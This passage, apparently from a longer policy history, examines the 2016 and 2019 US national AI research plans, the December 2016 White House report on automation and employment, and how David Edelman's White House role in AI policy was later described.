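The 2019 update kept all 28 subsection headings from the first six strategies of the 2016 plan, in the same order and with only trivial changes of wording. The NSTC added a new opening passage to each of the seven original strategies, and an eighth strategy on partnerships with industry, universities and allied countries. Michael Kratsios, the deputy US chief technology officer, told reporters that the landscape for AI research was "becoming increasingly complex" (Defense One, 2019), a phrase the 2016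 task force had also used.

The one-sentence summaries of the strategies changed more. In 2016, the summary of Strategy 3 called for research to understand AI's social implications as well as to design better systems. By 2019, it mentioned only technical ways to build ethical, legal and social concerns into AI. The summary of Strategy 7 shifted from measuring the research workforce to developing it. Overall, though, the evidence supports the judgment in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020) that the update "maintained the predominance of the 2016 plan".

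O'Reilly's *The Great Deception of the 2016 RFI*, a chapter of *At the Speed of Irrelevance*, uses this overlap to accuse the Trump White House of taking credit for Obama's work. It argues that the American AI plan was essentially still the 2016 plan, and that OSTP kept this from Trump, who could then make "first-ever" claims. As an example, it quotes OSTP's description of Trump in February 2020 as the "first president to name artificial intelligence as an Administration R&D priority".

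The critics are right that the 2016 and 2019 plans overlap, but their charge of concealment is weak. In the letter that opens the 2019 update, Kratsios wrote that the first seven strategies continued from 2016. The NSTC called the earlier plan the first of its kind and even "prescient", although it credited "the Federal Government" rather than Obama. Others named Obama's administration, including Defense One and *Trump Administration Updates the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from the engineering society ASME.

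OSTP's claim about Trump is harder to defend. The 2016 main report recommended that the government "prioritize basic and long-term AI research" (Recommendation 13). The claim holds only if a recommendation from a council that the president oversees does not count as the president's own priority.

The Obama administration's 2016 research plan was the first national strategy for AI research, but whether it was the first national AI strategy depends on whether such a strategy must cover more than research. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, from the federal program that coordinates computing research, applies the term "national strategy" to the American AI Initiative, which Trump launched by executive order in February 2019. The order directed agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets, and it also covered data, technical standards and training. In 2016, the main report had addressed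 those other subjects through recommendations.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who favours light regulation, emphasizes the continuity between the two administrations in their use of non-binding rules, such as guidance and voluntary standards. The 2016 guidance for makers of self-driving cars fits this description, and so do both research plans, since neither prescribes a research agenda for any agency. The 2019 update offers little evidence for or against his view of regulation, because the NSTC deliberately left regulation out of it.

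### Later plans

The Biden administration revised the research plan in May 2023, keeping the eight strategies and adding a ninth on international collaboration. In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked for comments on another version.

Separately from the research plan, the White House published broader AI policies. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 drew more than 10,000 public comments, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), compared with 161 in 2016. Its three pillars were innovation, infrastructure and global influence. It kept a role for public research funding, and AEI's *The AI Action Plan* (2025) lists federal investment in foundational AI models among the plan's proposals.

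In March 2026 the Trump administration followed with a policy framework for Congress. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, noted that it left out algorithmic bias and transparency, both of which the NSTC had covered in 2016. The framework proposed legislation, so the omission does not show that agencies stopped funding research on these subjects. Unlike the 2016 recommendations, the framework called for a federal law that would override state laws.

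## Automation, jobs and Edelman's later account

In the main report, the National Science and Technology Council left the economics of AI to a later study, which it wanted the White House to publish by the end of 2016. Staff from five White House offices, including the NEC, wrote that study, which came out in December. Jeffrey Zients, the NEC's director, signed its covering letter along with Jason Furman, John Holdren, Megan Smith and Cecilia Muñoz of the Domestic Policy Council. The NEC's role in this report is therefore clearer than in the October ones, but the letter does not name the staff who wrote the report.

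Nextgov identified one co-author, Terah Lyons, the AI subcommittee's executive secretary, in a 2017 interview titled *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About*. Lyons said that work on the main report had convinced the staff that automation needed more concentrated study, and that they meant the December report as a "layup" for the incoming Trump administration. She doubted that the new White House would use the report, since it had not yet appointed a director of OSTP, a chief technology officer or a chair of the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA). The interview does not mention Edelman.

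### Which jobs were exposed

The Executive Office of the President made no forecast of its own for total job losses but reported two outside estimates. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace over the next decade or two, and concluded that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations. Most jobs combine tasks a machine could do with tasks it could not, so they estimated that only 9 percent of jobs were at risk of disappearing completely.

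In both studies the risk fell mainly on people with low pay or little education. The CEA sorted Frey and Osborne's results by wage and got 83 percent for jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 percent for those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent for those paying more. The text of the December report describes these figures as the share of jobs under pressure, but its chart labels them "median probability of automation", a different measure. Lower-paid jobs are more at risk on either measure. In the OECD study, 44 percent of American workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree or more.

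This pattern depended on what machines could do at the time. The team believed that AI could not yet replicate creativity, human judgment or general intelligence, and that these limits protected many well-paid occupations. Now that language models can write software, a degree is much weaker evidence that a job is safe from automation.

The team noted that shrinking and closing businesses eliminated about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses added slightly more. A loss of 9 percent over ten or twenty years is small by comparison, but a driver whose occupation is shrinking may have to learn a new trade instead of applying for the same job elsewhere, as a cook can when a restaurant closes. Workers who lost their jobs in past plant closures and relocations were still earning at least 10 percent less ten years later.

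The CEA produced its own estimate for self-driving vehicles. It identified occupations that consist largely of driving, then judged what share of the jobs in each the technology might replace or substantially change. It gave school bus drivers a low share because someone would still have to look after the children.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2015 | Share threatened | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
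| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 80–100% | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 20–60% | 165,300–495,910 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,560 | 30–40% | 151,670–202,220 |
| Self-employed ride-service drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 60–100% | 108,580–180,960 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 60–100% | 101,170–168,620 |
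| Total | 3,723,930 | | 2,196,940–3,089,990 |

Heavy-truck drivers account for more than half of the total, so the result depends mostly on the 80 to 100 percent share for that occupation. The CEA said it based the shares on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of planned technology, but it did not show how it arrived at each one. It also warned that the change could take decades.

emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 2* (2016), a blog post published ten days after the report, objected that the count left out indirect losses, such as those among dispatchers and staff at roadside restaurants, and that the White House gave no number for the jobs AI would create. The CEA did say that its figure was not a net one, and it described four kinds of work that might grow: working alongside AI, developing it, supervising it, and adapting roads and other systems to it. The criticism is still fair,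 because without a figure for either new jobs or indirect losses, a reader cannot tell whether self-driving vehicles would raise or lower employment. The team thought higher wages and more leisure were the most plausible outcome because wages had usually risen with productivity in the past. Leaving out a number for new jobs was better than inventing one, since many would depend on technologies that did not yet exist.

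Other early responses were more favorable. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI, Automation and the U.S. Economy* (2017) treated the report as further evidence that both business and government needed well-considered strategies for AI.

### Furman's worry and the White House's proposals

Furman had set out part of the economic argument at the New York workshop in July. The December report quotes him as saying that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough" of it. He was worried because productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour, was growing slowly. In the United States it had grown by 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 but by only 1.0 percent in the decade after 2005, which held back wages. Industrial robots had added an estimated 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Furman's position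 is compatible with concern about drivers and cashiers, because a technology can make a country richer while leaving some of its workers worse off.

The team therefore recommended that the government invest in AI, educate and train people for the jobs that remained, and help those who lost out. The proposed investment included a larger, more diverse AI workforce and research on cyberdefense. The education proposals covered preschool, where the United States ranked 28th of 38 OECD countries for enrollment of four-year-olds, and two free years of community college.

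For adults, the main idea was to increase federal spending on job training sixfold, from $3 billion to $18 billion a year, which would match Germany's spending as a share of the economy. At $6,000 per person, the extra $15 billion would train another 2.5 million people a year, compared with about 175,000 in the main federal program at the time. The estimate did not cover how many of them would end up in good jobs. The team cited research suggesting that apprentices could earn as much as $300,000 more over a lifetime, but evaluations of ordinary job-search help found that it got people into work only one or two weeks sooner.

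The team wanted every state to offer 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, with up to 52 more where unemployment was high. It also supported wage insurance, which would replace up to half of the lost pay when a displaced worker took a lower-paid job. A driver who went from $24 an hour to $18 could receive up to $3 an hour. Other proposals included a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and higher taxes on capital gains.

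Obama had already proposed many of these measures for other reasons, and the team said most of them would matter with or without AI. The National Science and Technology Council had made a similar argument about superintelligence in October. The December team said more about what should change its advice. If job losses approached Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate, the unemployment insurance system might need a significant upgrade, and the government might have to consider creating jobs. This condition is useful, but the estimate covers a decade or two, and officials would not want to wait that long to find out whether it has been met.

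### Edelman's interview in March 2017

Edelman discussed the same problems with The Washington Post in March 2017, as he was moving to MIT. The edited transcript, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *What former Obama technology adviser says about on robots, jobs and cyberwarfare*, does not mention the 2016 reports. Any overlap between his views and the reports shows that he shared the administration's thinking, but not that he helped write them.

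When the interviewer complained that talk of retraining was always abstract, Edelman cited TechHire, a program Obama had announced in 2015. He described a "formula" in which a community college or similar institution teaches, employers specify which vacancies they need to fill and which certificates they require, and the city government takes part. The jobs he had in mind, such as maintaining hotel Wi-Fi, require technical skills but not a four-year degree. The December report also promotes TechHire and training geared to employers' needs, and in July Furman had put skills, training and job-search help first. Edelman was more specific than the report or Furman about what employers should do, but he gave no figure for spending, the most concrete part of the White House's training plan.

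The interviewer then asked whether Edelman could imagine a program for automation similar to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that retrains workers who lose their jobs because of trade. "Yes. I could", he said, but he added that government could not do everything. He said academics would have to find out which kinds of retraining work, and employers would have to reconsider sending jobs abroad. In December, the White House team had suggested exploring whether to extend the trade program to people displaced by automation. The passage from Furman's speech reprinted in the December report does not discuss the idea.

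Such a program would need rules for who qualifies. The White House team acknowledged that the effects of automation are hard to separate from those of globalization and weaker competition, and a warehouse worker might lose a job because of all three. Wage insurance, which Edelman did not mention, avoids this difficulty if it covers displaced workers whatever the cause, so it looks like the better proposal.

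Edelman and Furman were sceptical of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, for different reasons. Edelman objected that most social programs help only people who need support. He credited this criticism to the economists he respected most, without naming them, and said that supporters had not adequately answered it. A supporter could reply that taxes can recover the payment from people who do not need it. Edelman welcomed Silicon Valley's interest in the idea as a sign that technology companies were thinking about the social consequences of their products.

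Furman criticized proposals to replace some or all of the existing safety net, such as food assistance and Medicaid, with a basic income. He thought automation would not make most people unemployable, but would leave some without the skills for the new jobs or unable to find them. Policy should therefore help people into work rather than give up on the possibility. This is a strong argument as long as there are enough jobs. However, the December report also includes a scenario, which the team called speculative, in which AI drastically reduces the need for workers and society has to distribute income by some means other than wages. Furman's objection would no longer apply in that case, but Edelman's would still need an answer.

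Edelman acknowledged that retraining would not help everyone. Teaching everyone to code was "not going to work", he said, because some people cannot easily change occupations or want to stay where they live. The really hard question was what to do for them, and he said, "I don't have the answer". The White House team did have proposals to help, including better broadband, cheaper housing in cities with jobs and aid for struggling communities. The team said it was unsure how many jobs AI would affect and how soon, whereas Edelman doubted that anyone had a complete remedy. Lyons was also cautious, and wanted governments to test remedies such as basic income on a small scale first. Finland had just begun a basic income experiment, but Lyons warned that a policy that worked there might fail in a larger and more diverse country.

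### What Edelman has said since

No public statement by Edelman about the 2016 workshops or reports has been found, though one may exist in a recorded talk or podcast. At MIT's AI Policy Congress in 2019, he said that the era of "moving fast and breaking everything" was over where AI affected public trust, according to MIT News. His fullest account of White House work on AI, a January 2020 opinion article in The Washington Post, is about an earlier project.

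In the article, Edelman argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI, not the technology as a whole. He suggested that the European Parliament pass 20 or 30 bills for different parts of the economy instead of one comprehensive law. He welcomed new guidance from the Trump White House that required agencies to identify and guard against the risks of AI, but regretted that it left out the government's own systems, which the 2016 main report had covered. He thought that a safe and effective diagnostic system should be lawful even if it could not explain its conclusions, since scientists do not fully understand how Tylenol relieves pain either.

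Edelman's preference for rules suited to each use resembles the main report's approach, but he traced it to 2014. He wrote that he and White House colleagues had tried that year to assess how AI would change policy in areas from criminal justice to health care, and had learned that no single approach fits all of them. He was very probably describing the White House's May 2014 report *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, because its title nearly matches the phrase he recalled them using, "seizing opportunities while preserving our values".

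The boldest claim in Edelman's later biographies comes from Leigh Bureau, a speakers' agency, which advertises him as co-author in 2014 of the country's "first Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Strategy". This is probably the 2014 big data report, and if so, the agency has added AI to its name. When Calvin University introduced Edelman for a lecture in January 2018, it listed the "Big Data Report to the President" among the White House documents he had co-authored, without calling it an AI strategy.

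AI became more prominent in descriptions of Edelman's government career after he left. While he was still at the NEC, neither Worth magazine nor his official biography listed AI among his responsibilities. In 2020, the Institute for Education's *Artificial Intelligence in Human Context* credited him with having "shaped" many foundational American policies, including those on AI. Edelman had founded the institute's AI program, so this is not an independent assessment. Brookings, where he is a nonresident fellow, uses the milder word "advanced" for a similar list covering his White House and State Department years.

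MIT's descriptions are more restrained. MIT Seminar XXI's *R. David Edelman Session Overview* gives his White House title and mentions AI only when describing his research at the university. A 2025 biography for an MIT Technology Review event likewise lists his White House post separately from his leadership of AI policy research at MIT. None of these biographies mentions the main report, the research plan or the December report. Calvin University's list covers presidential reports and national strategies, so they would have fit there, but the university presented the list as a selection.
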